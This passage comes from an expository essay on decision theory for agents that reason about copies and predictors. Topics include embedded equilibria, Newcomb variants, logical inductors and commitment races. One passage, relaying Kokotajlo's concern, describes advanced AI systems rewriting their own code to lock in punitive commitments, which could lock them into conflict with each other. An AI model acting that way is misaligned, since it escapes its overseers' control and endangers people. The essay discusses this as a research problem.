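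α / (α + (1 − α)mₖ).

Suppose α is 0.3, so both agents defect at first, and that half the policies, by weight, defect in the first round and 40% defect in both of the first two. The weight of the copy hypothesis rises from 0.3 to 0.46 and then to 0.52, because a copy was certain to match and an independent agent might not have. Both agents cooperate in the third round. They match again, so the weight keeps rising, and they cooperate from then on. Their priors have a grain of truth because the set includes the policy they both follow, which defects twice and then always cooperates.

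The agents may also never start to cooperate. If 40% of the policies would keep defecting forever, the weight of the copy hypothesis passes 1/2 only if α is above 0.4/1.4, or about 0.286. Below that, two exact copies defect in every round, even though their choices have always matched.

Matching also doesn't show that the other agent is a copy. Suppose α is 0.6 and the agent's opponent is a machine that always cooperates. The agent cooperates in the first round, the two match, and the agent becomes more confident that its opponent is a copy. It keeps cooperating and gets 2 per round, when it could get 3 by defecting. A single defection would reveal the mistake, but the agent never defects because it expects a lower payoff from doing so and cares only about the current round.

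### How similar are two policies?

Meulemans and colleagues measure how much an agent's policy indicates about the world around it, including the other agents. Let w(λ) be the prior weight of a universe that combines a policy π with an environment ν, and let w(π) and w(ν) be the total weights of that policy and that environment across all universes. The *degree of functional similarity* in the universe is

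log [w(λ) / (w(π)w(ν))].

It is zero when the universe has the weight it would have if policy and environment were independent. Its average over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, a standard measure of how much one helps to predict the other.

In the three-hypothesis example, the universe in which both players always cooperate has weight 0.4, and so do the policy and the environment it combines. Its similarity is log₂(0.4/0.16), or about 1.3 bits. (The definition assumes that every history is possible, so "always" here means "almost always".) The universe with the coins has a similarity of log₂(0.2/0.04), or about 2.3 bits. The coin-tossing players are the most similar by this measure because someone who learns that one player is tossing a coin can be sure that the other is too. But the result of one player's toss gives no information about the result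 of the other's. A player deciding whether to cooperate needs to know the gap between the probabilities of cooperation, and high similarity doesn't guarantee a large gap.

The measure also doesn't require the policies to be alike. A prior that always paired cooperators with defectors would also score highly. Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge this, but keep the name because they are interested in priors that link agents through real similarities. They say agents may be similar because they have a common origin, like organisms that share genes, or because they independently arrived at the same solution to a similar problem.

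They also argue that an agent should expect such similarities because they make a universe simpler. A program for a universe with two identical agents needs to describe only one of them, so it is about half as long as a program for a universe with two different agents of the same complexity. They prove that policy and environment are never independent under a prior that gives more weight to universes with shorter programs in the standard way, whatever programming language is used to measure length.

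They say this would support a large α in their example, but that seems doubtful. Their prior already gives each copy universe more weight than each universe with two particular different policies, because it multiplies by the weight of a second policy only when that policy is separate. But α compares the total weight of the copy universes with the total weight of the others, and there are far more of the others. How large α should be seems to depend on how briefly the chosen language can express "the other agent is a copy". The theorem shows that some dependence is always present, but not that it is strong enough to make cooperation worthwhile.

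### Equilibria for embedded agents

In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is an embedded best response to its beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict the course of play. Meulemans and colleagues built this concept from Kalai and Lehrer's work and Spohn's dependency equilibria. Like Spohn, they use a sequence of distributions to define what an agent should expect from an act with probability zero. Spohn describes both players with one joint distribution, but in a subjective embedded equilibrium each agent has its own beliefs, and agents may disagree about anything that never happens.

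They prove that embedded agents approach such an equilibrium under these conditions:

- the agents repeat one game forever, see every act and know their own payoffs;
- each agent's beliefs have a grain of truth about the actual universe, including its own policy;
- each agent's beliefs have a grain of uncertainty;
- each agent follows an embedded best response.

Then for any margin of error ε, there is a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents' policies and beliefs form a subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game, with beliefs that may be wrong by up to ε. If the agents' initial beliefs treat all the players' policies as independent, play also approaches a Nash equilibrium, as in Kalai and Lehrer's theorem.

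The grain of truth is harder to guarantee than for decoupled agents, because an agent's prior helps determine its policy, and that policy is part of the universe the prior must include. Meulemans and colleagues show that reflective oracles solve this version of the problem too. They also construct a second oracle, which answers questions only about the predictions of one universal prior. This oracle more naturally handles programs that never finish, but all agents must share that prior, and they can only approximate perfect planning.

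The theorem allows less dependence than it may seem to. In the actual universe, the players' choices are independent given the history. If an agent's beliefs are exactly right and it gives both acts a positive probability, it must consider the other player equally likely to cooperate whichever act it takes. It would then do better to defect in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. So Spohn's example in which each player cooperates half the time and the two usually match is not a subjective embedded equilibrium of the single-round game.

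Joint cooperation is an equilibrium only because of what each player believes would happen if she defected. She can be sure, as in Spohn's treatment of joint cooperation, that the other player would defect too. Neither player ever defects, so nothing they observe contradicts this belief. Their observations wouldn't contradict the belief that the other player would go on cooperating either, but a player who believed that would defect, and the equilibrium would collapse.

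Meulemans and colleagues define an *embedded equilibrium* as a common standard for judging such beliefs. All the agents know each other's policies and share a distribution over the universes that are possible given how the agents are related. They use the actual probabilities for acts they sometimes take and the shared distribution for acts they never take. Joint cooperation is an embedded equilibrium for twins if the distribution includes only universes in which they match. Every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium if the distribution keeps the other players' policies fixed.

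If all the agents start with the same beliefs, and the theorem's other conditions hold, their play comes close to that of an approximate embedded equilibrium. If they start with different beliefs, it can fail to do so, because some subjective embedded equilibria produce play that no embedded equilibrium does. The theory takes the shared prior distribution as given. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that it might reflect genetic kinship, or a designer's decision to have an agent play only against itself. Someone who doubts that the twins' choices are linked can reject this distribution, just as she can reject Leslie's counterfactual or an arrow in a logical-causal graph.

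### When agents must also learn their payoffs

Outside repeated games, agents may have to learn the payoffs of their actions and may see only part of what happens. Subjective embedded equilibrium then excludes very little. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in any environment, any combination of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Each agent only has to believe that any other action would be disastrous, a belief it never tests because it never takes another action. Such beliefs are harder to sustain when the payoffs are known. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, no agent can believe that cooperating alone is best.

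An agent with broad enough beliefs has some reason to experiment, but it may still not do so if it thinks the result could be disastrous. Meulemans and colleagues suggest adapting methods that make agents explore more. Exploration could correct mistaken beliefs about payoffs, but it is hard to use as a test of whether twins' choices are linked, because the result depends on how the twins decide when to experiment. If each twin tosses her own coin, then when one experiments the other usually won't, and will seem unaffected. If both follow the same predetermined sequence, they will always experiment together and seem perfectly linked.

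In this wider setting, a decoupled agent can also learn to cooperate with its copy. Meulemans and colleagues give it a hypothesis that the environment copies whatever it does, with the same weight α as before. It then begins to cooperate under the same conditions as the embedded agent. The embedded agent treats its act as evidence of what a copy will do, while the decoupled agent falsely believes that its act causes the copy's act. Both agents behave the same way, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour which kind of dependence each believes in.

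Meulemans and colleagues say that simplicity better justifies an agent's belief that the other player is a copy of it than a belief that the environment copies its choices. But "the other player does whatever I do" is also a short description. The stronger objection to the second belief is that, under the rules of the game, the players choose at the same moment and neither can see the other's choice.

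### Why the agents reason evidentially

An embedded agent could instead follow causal decision theory by updating its hypotheses on what it observes but not on the act it is considering. Meulemans and colleagues chose evidential reasoning because it allows agents to cooperate in new ways, and because it suits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. They leave out functional decision theory because it is hard to formalise in their setting.

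Neither reason shows that evidential reasoning is correct. The agent that cooperates with a simple machine also cooperates in a new way and loses a point in every round. The framework gives the agent a consistent way to calculate how good the news of an act would be, but it doesn't answer the objection that an act can be good news without doing any good, as in the termite letter case.

A practical reason for this approach is that it fits current AI models. Many AI agents run on *foundation models*, large models trained to predict text and other data. Such a model can predict the agent's own acts and its observations as parts of one sequence, as an embedded agent does. Several agents may also run on the same model, which gives them a common origin. Meulemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, therefore offer their agents as an idealised picture of these systems. They contrast these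 agents with those produced by common training methods, which start from a predictive model but then reinforce whatever earned rewards in the past. They argue that when other agents are learning too, an agent should choose its acts using predictions of how the others will change.

The theorems don't carry over directly to trained models, which aren't exact Bayesian reasoners with a guaranteed grain of truth and can't consult a reflective oracle. Meulemans and colleagues prove that even an agent whose prior has a grain of truth can fail to reach a best response if it plans only a fixed number of steps ahead and uses predictions of its own behaviour for the rest.

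A trained model's predictions are also likely to be least reliable for acts it rarely takes. If most of the defections in its training data came from erratic players, it may predict erratic play after defecting, whoever the opponent is. An agent that always cooperates produces no new data about what happens when it defects, even though it chooses to cooperate based on its prediction of what would happen if it defected.

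## Is there a fact about which of two computations depends on the other?

When two programs' outputs are correlated, each is evidence about the other. An agent working out what would follow from its act also needs to know which output depends on the other, because it has to decide which facts change with the act and which stay fixed. In Newcomb's problem, functional theorists let the prediction change with the agent's choice. This seems natural if a powerful predictor has worked out what a simpler agent will do, but sometimes the agent can instead work out what the predictor will do.

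### An agent that can calculate the prediction

In a problem called *agent simulates predictor*, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor. It runs the predictor's program and finds out whether the opaque box holds the million. Taking both boxes then pays $1,000 more either way, so the agent takes both. The predictor isn't powerful enough to run the agent's program, but it can reason in general terms that such an agent will take both boxes whatever it finds, so it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent gets $1,000. An agent too weak to calculate the prediction could have got the million.

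*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a formal version due to Slepnev, along with a similar case in which the agent succeeds. The agent and the predictor both search for proofs, one using Peano arithmetic and the other using ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. The predictor fills the box if it proves that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, and so on down, and takes the first act for which it finds one.

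| | Predictor searches | Agent searches | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | Peano arithmetic, without limit | ZFC, up to a fixed length | $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | ZFC, up to a fixed length | Peano arithmetic, without limit | $1,000 |

The agent that trusts its predictor can't run the predictor's unlimited search, but it can prove that the predictor will expect it to take one box exactly when it does. It therefore proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000, and takes one box. The agent that simulates its predictor can trace a limited search step by step, and so prove what is in the box. If the box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. If the box is empty, it proves that taking both pays $1,000 and finds no proof of anything better. It takes both boxes in either case, and the predictor has a short proof of this, so it leaves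 the box empty.

One commenter points out that the losing agent can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it may be right not to trust the prediction. This is a fair defence, but it doesn't justify treating the prediction as fixed just because the agent can calculate it. The predictor can calculate the agent's act too, so the ability to calculate can't show which depends on the other.

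### Logical time

Mathematical facts don't happen at any particular time, but a reasoner has to reach some of them before others. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) calls this order *logical time*. Suppose a chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the rest of the game in her head, loses, and decides against the move. Her real move is logically later than the imagined game because it depends on how that game went. An agent that predicts another is trying to be logically later than the act it predicts. In a Nash equilibrium, each player responds to the other, as if each were logically later than the other.

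Logical order can differ from order in time. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a researcher who has obtained a wealthy agent's original source code. He can release a virus that will cost him and the agent at least $150 million each unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. After he gets the code but before he decides, the agent can rewrite itself to refuse. A causal reasoner leaves itself as it is, because nothing it does now can change the researcher's copy. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. He had to work out from the original code whether the agent would rewrite itself, so his forecast is logically later than the agent's decision, even though he obtained the code earlier.

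One way to make logical time more definite is to order facts by proof length. But stronger axioms often allow shorter proofs, so a reasoner can be later in logical time either by searching further or by assuming more. In the agent simulates predictor problem, the agent searches further and the predictor assumes more. Each can foresee the other, and the agent's weaker axioms keep it from noticing the loop. Demski thinks learning reduces this ambiguity, because a reasoner with more time can learn to predict what stronger axioms would prove. But two such reasoners can still predict each other well by studying similar agents.

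Demski also suggests that logical time could help strangers cooperate. A player can consider versions of the same game in which both players have had less time to think, and copy what the other did there. This applies *tit-for-tat*, a familiar strategy for repeated games, to a game the players meet only once. Cooper and colleagues' programs do something similar when they simulate earlier rounds. But repeated games have many equilibria, including some in which the players nearly always defect, and two players may not consider the same earlier games. Demski offers logical time only as an aid to intuition.

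### Races to commit

Although the logically later player can respond to the other's choice, the earlier player can force a response. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly throws away her steering wheel leaves the other driver to choose between swerving and crashing. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that agents who care only about consequences often have a reason to commit early in this way. Such an agent gives in to commitments it knows about, so it gains by committing before it learns what the others have done. Here "before" refers to the order in which each agent learns and decides, not to clock time.

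Suppose each driver in chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, either commits to going straight without learning anything about the other, or waits. If only one commits, the other finds out and swerves, so the one who committed gets 3 and the other gets 1. If both wait, both swerve and get 2 each. If both commit, they crash and get 0. Let p be the probability that the other driver commits. The expected payoff is 3(1 − p) for committing and p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − p for waiting, so committing is better whenever p is below 1/2. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each commits half the time and they crash in a quarter of their games. Each averages 1.5, less than the 2 each would get if both waited.

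Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with advanced AI systems, which could commit themselves by rewriting their own code. Two of them might each resolve to punish any unfair demand, but use different standard rules for what is fair, and end up locked into a war when they met. Kokotajlo argues that even capable systems might not foresee this, because the pressure to be early makes them commit while they still know too little, though he isn't certain that the problem is serious. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI means artificial superintelligence, at first proposed that agents avoid simulating each other until they have committed. Its author soon found a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the scheme might stop a small clash of commitments from turning into a disaster.

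These races make it hard to treat the direction of dependence as a fixed fact about two agents. Whichever agent stops thinking earlier makes the other's choice depend on its own, and each decides when to stop. One could reply that the direction is still fixed, because each agent's code already determines when it will stop. But then we would have to know how both programs behave to say which depends on which, and an agent that is still deciding doesn't know that.

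### A market in mathematical claims

An agent might not need a direction of dependence if it relies on conditional probabilities alone. It would then need sensible probabilities for facts it hasn't worked out, such as another program's output. A *logical inductor*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, supplies them by running an imaginary market. Simple programs called traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if a mathematical statement is true, and a contract's price serves as the statement's probability. The inductor sets prices so that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If the prices kept missing a pattern that such a trader could spot, the trader could keep profiting from it, so the prices come to reflect the pattern, often long before anyone could prove it.

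Suppose the market prices "both programs cooperate" at 0.45, "both defect" at 0.45, and each of the two mismatches at 0.05. Given that the first program cooperates, the second cooperates with probability 0.45/0.5, or 0.9. Given that the first defects, the second cooperates with probability 0.1. This gap of 0.8 is large enough to make cooperating worthwhile in the standard prisoner's dilemma. The programs don't have to share any code. If a programmer edits one to break ties differently, the correlation falls only to the extent that traders find ties matter.

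The correlation can also disappear as the inductor learns, because once it predicts both outputs with certainty, neither is evidence about the other. Demski says that agents that choose by logical induction roughly converge on correlated equilibria when they play each other, so in the prisoner's dilemma both defect. Exact twins would presumably be an exception, since an inductor that had observed only matching outputs would have no basis to predict a mismatch.

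The prices are least reliable for acts that the agent is nearly sure it won't take. In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant returns to the agent choosing between five dollars and ten. A trader can bet that the agent will be paid very little if it takes the ten, with the bet cancelled if it takes the five. If the trader has enough money to move the price, the agent takes the five, and the trader gets its stake back and can make the same bet next time. The agent can keep taking the five forever, much as if it had found a spurious proof each time.

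The underlying problem is division by a very small number. If the market prices "the agent takes the ten" at 0.001 and "the agent takes the ten and is paid ten dollars" at 0.0001, the conditional probability of being paid is 0.1. It should be 1, so an error of less than 0.001 in the second price makes the conditional probability wrong by 0.9.

### Experiments that other agents foresee

The usual remedy is *exploration*, in which the agent occasionally acts at random. Bets about neglected acts then get settled, and traders who bet wrongly lose money. With the two bills, an agent that picks at random in 1% of its choices loses an average of only 2.5 cents per choice.

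What an agent learns from experimenting depends on whether other agents foresee its experiments. Suppose Newcomb's predictor forecasts the agent's usual choice but not its random departures from it. An agent that usually takes one box gets $1,001,000 when it experiments by taking both. It concludes that taking both pays more and changes its habit, and the predictor begins to leave the opaque box empty. Experiments with taking one box now yield nothing, so the agent doesn't change back. If the predictor had foreseen the departures too, the original experiment would have yielded $1,000, and the agent would have kept taking one box and getting $1,000,000. The agent correctly records the results of its experiments in both cases, but it learns what its habit is worth only when the predictor foresees them.

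When both boxes are transparent and the predictor never makes a mistake, an agent can't test what happens if it sees a full box and takes both. In *CDT=EDT=UDT*, Demski considers an agent that uses a logical inductor in this situation. It sees a full box only in rounds when it is going to take that box alone, so it can believe anything about what would happen if it took both. A trader with enough starting money can make the agent take one box by betting that taking both would be catastrophic, or make it take both by betting that this would be wonderful. In the second case, the agent sees a full box only in rounds when it explores by taking one. It therefore becomes nearly certain that it takes one box whenever it sees a full one, although its normal rule is to take both.

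### Finding arrows between mathematical facts

In *Operationalizing FDT* (March 2026), Vivek Hebbar proposed a way to infer the direction of logical dependence from correlations, much as statisticians infer the direction of physical causation. He checks which facts become independent of each other, or stop being independent, once we know certain others. Some mathematical facts seem to hold because of others. For example, the fact that a power of 3 and a power of 5 differ by 2 in exactly two cases seems to depend on calculations such as 27 − 25 = 2, rather than the other way round.

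Suppose programs A and B have nothing in common, and program C outputs "yes" if and only if both of them do. Someone who has run none of the programs thinks A and B are each 50% likely to output "yes", independently of each other. If she learns that C outputs "no", her probability that A outputs "yes" falls to 1/3. If she then learns that B outputs "yes", it falls to zero. A and B were independent until she learned C's output, as we would expect if arrows ran from A and B to C. If C had been a common source of A and B, they would have been correlated at first and independent once she knew C's output.

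With only two correlated facts, an arrow in either direction fits equally well. Hebbar acknowledges that different graphs can fit the same correlations but imply different results when we intervene. He expects there are usually enough other facts to rule out a false arrow.

The method also requires a reasoner who doesn't yet know the programs' outputs. Once she has run all three programs, she gives every output a probability of 0 or 1, and the correlations vanish. Hebbar suggests going back to a state in which she didn't know the outputs, for instance by using the prices that a logical inductor set at an earlier step.

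Hebbar instead compares the arguments for two facts. The facts are linked if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than their shortest separate proofs combined. If each fact takes 1,000 lines to prove and both together take 1,100, the proofs share about 900 lines. People are often confident of things they can't prove, so he would extend this to *heuristic arguments*, which give good reason to accept a conclusion without proving it.

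This comparison works even for someone who already knows both facts. But a commenter asks how it could represent negative dependence, since having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove. The proof of what my twin does shares nearly all its lines with the proof of what I do. The same is true for a machine that runs my procedure and then does the opposite, so counting shared lines doesn't distinguish the machine from my twin.

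The agent-simulates-predictor problem is hard to represent in a graph of this kind. The predictor forecasts the agent's choice by reasoning about the agent, and the agent calculates that forecast before acting, so there is a case for an arrow in each direction. An ordinary causal graph can't contain both. To get the million, the agent has to keep the arrow from its choice to the prediction and ignore the one from the prediction to its choice.

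### What the hitchhiker has to forget

Even an agent with the right graph needs a rule for supposing that it chooses differently. Hebbar tests the possible rules on *Parfit's hitchhiker*, a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is stranded in the desert. A driver who predicts people accurately will take her to town only if she would pay him on arrival. Hebbar values the rescue at 1,000 and the payment at 1, so travellers who would pay get 999 and the rest get nothing. But once she is in town, paying costs her 1 and gains her nothing.

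In a physical graph, whatever is downstream of an act lies in the future, so the agent can't have observed it. In a logical graph, she may already have observed something downstream of her choice. For example, her rescue depends on whether her procedure pays, and she can already see that she is in town. She therefore has to decide whether to forget such facts before she supposes that her procedure pays or refuses, and whether to cut the arrows that lead into her choice, as Pearl does when he models an intervention.

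| | Keep downstream facts | Forget downstream facts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | refuses to pay | pays |
| Leave incoming arrows | refuses to pay | pays |

An agent who neither cuts the incoming arrows nor forgets downstream facts is following ordinary evidential theory. For the hitchhiker, only forgetting makes a difference. Cutting matters in a logical version of XOR blackmail, where you find a proof early in life that you will either die soon or set fire to $10, but not both. Burning the money isn't upstream of your death. If you only forget downstream facts, you burn the money because doing so is good news, but if you also cut the incoming arrows, you keep it.

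Hebbar's best guess is that we should both forget and cut, but he is unsure whether that is better than forgetting alone. Forgetting alone leaves the arrows in place, which seems more likely to support cooperation between distant agents, and he finds that appealing. He also doubts that anyone could find such a proof about burning money unless the two events were logically connected.

Forgetting also has a drawback. The hitchhiker who pays is acting as if she might still be in the desert, and the same step would lead MacAskill's agent to take the box in which she can see a bomb. Hebbar allows that someone might reject this step and hold that the hitchhiker should pay only if she has committed herself to paying.

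He admits several other gaps. His procedure starts with an intuitive guess at the graph and uses the correlations only to check and revise it. It also never lets the agent update on what it observes, because of a problem that arises in the Sleeping Beauty case. Experimenters wake her once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she can't remember having woken before. On one common view, she should think tails twice as likely as heads when she wakes, since tails means an extra awakening. If she also reasons that her choice of bet settles what she does on both awakenings, she counts the extra awakening twice and accepts odds of 4 to 1 on tails.

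Hebbar's agent avoids this by never updating on observations, but it may still learn from logical arguments. It could learn that 6288 + 1048 = 7336 by doing the sum, but not by reading the answer off a calculator. Hebbar calls this boundary "arbitrary and ugly" and doesn't know whether there is a better way.

He persists because he thinks physical causal theory does worse. In one of his examples, someone simulates a deterministic agent three times in identical circumstances. The agent gets $1,000 if at least two of the copies press a button, and loses $1 for each copy that presses. A causal reasoner asks what her own press would add. If the other two press, she gets the $1,000 anyway, and if neither does, one press isn't enough. So she doesn't press, and gets nothing, although three presses would have brought her $997. The example is a good reason to want some link besides the causal one,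 but it doesn't show that the link needs a direction, because an evidential reasoner presses the button too.

Demski defends the view that conditional probabilities are enough. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), he argues that what an agent expects would happen if it took an action should match what it expects given that it does take that action. If the two differ, someone can offer the agent a set of bets that it will accept but that together guarantee a loss. He still worries about evidential agents at Troll Bridge. Earlier, in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, he noted that his arguments for this sort of view all seem to assume that every act has a positive probability. And even if the two expectations must match, the argument doesn't determine what either of them should be.

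### Beliefs that no outcome can test

Suppose two people have to decide together whether to cooperate with a distant agent whose behaviour they can't calculate. Both think it will cooperate with probability 0.9 if they do. Ines thinks it would cooperate with probability 0.3 if they defected, and Olav thinks 0.85. With the standard payoffs, both think cooperating is worth 1.8. Ines thinks defecting is worth 1.6 and Olav thinks it is worth 2.7, so they disagree about what to do. If they cooperate and then learn what the agent did, the result can't settle their disagreement, because they made the same prediction about it.

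Martín Soto discusses disagreements like this one in a series of posts called *Counterfactuals and Updatelessness*. He argues that beliefs about such correlations have no direct ground truth, because people take only one of the acts and there is no mathematical fact about what would have happened if they had taken another. But people form these beliefs using *heuristics*, general rules of thumb for guessing what programs will do. They use the same heuristics for the act they take as for the acts they don't, so the heuristics get tested even though some of the beliefs they produce never will be.

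Soto therefore proposes that Ines and Olav compare the heuristics behind their estimates on other mathematical questions, where they can check the answers, and rely on the heuristics that predict better. If each of them uses a logical inductor, they can take the traders that have done best in each market and combine their bets. Running one market with all the traders would be better, because a trader may have done well only against poor rivals, but it would take far more computation. Soto acknowledges that testing can go too far. They may need an advanced heuristic to judge an act, but be unable to acquire it without also learning that they will never take that act.

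This is a sensible way to settle how strongly two programs' outputs are correlated. But every test question is about what some program does, not what it would have done if another program's output had been different. Two heuristics could do equally well on all the tests and still disagree about the act that nobody takes. Soto accepts this risk because all prediction relies on rules that worked elsewhere working again. That is true, but someone who predicts the result of an untried experiment can usually check the prediction by running the experiment.

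Those who believe in an objective structure can answer that some of the relevant facts don't depend on anyone's heuristics. Once we have chosen a formal system, the overlap between the shortest proofs of two statements is a mathematical fact. Soto himself thinks there is a small chance that an objective criterion exists. According to a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, in 2023 he seemed interested in whether a picture of one impossible world could stay stable as computing power grew. An ordinary logical inductor doesn't seem to offer such a picture, because the longer it runs, the more probability it assigns to the program's real output, and its beliefs about the alternative rest on smaller and smaller probabilities.

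Demski makes a more hopeful suggestion in *CDT=EDT=UDT*. An agent facing the transparent boxes can run its own program on the sight of a full box, even if it never sees one, to find out what it would do. It can also observe that the large box is empty in rounds when it would take both. This gives it data on the consequences of a rule it never gets to carry out. Benson-Tilsen's *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* describes agents that learn in a related way, by computing what other agents in a series did and what various traders predicted. Demski couldn't turn his observation into a working method, and he no longer endorses that direction, though he stands by most of the observations.

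Twins could collect the same kind of data over many games in which their shared program varied, and would find that their acts always matched. Soto's method would favour any heuristic that predicted this, and Hebbar would have good grounds for drawing an arrow from the program to both acts. But Lewis would still defect, because he never disputed that twins act alike.
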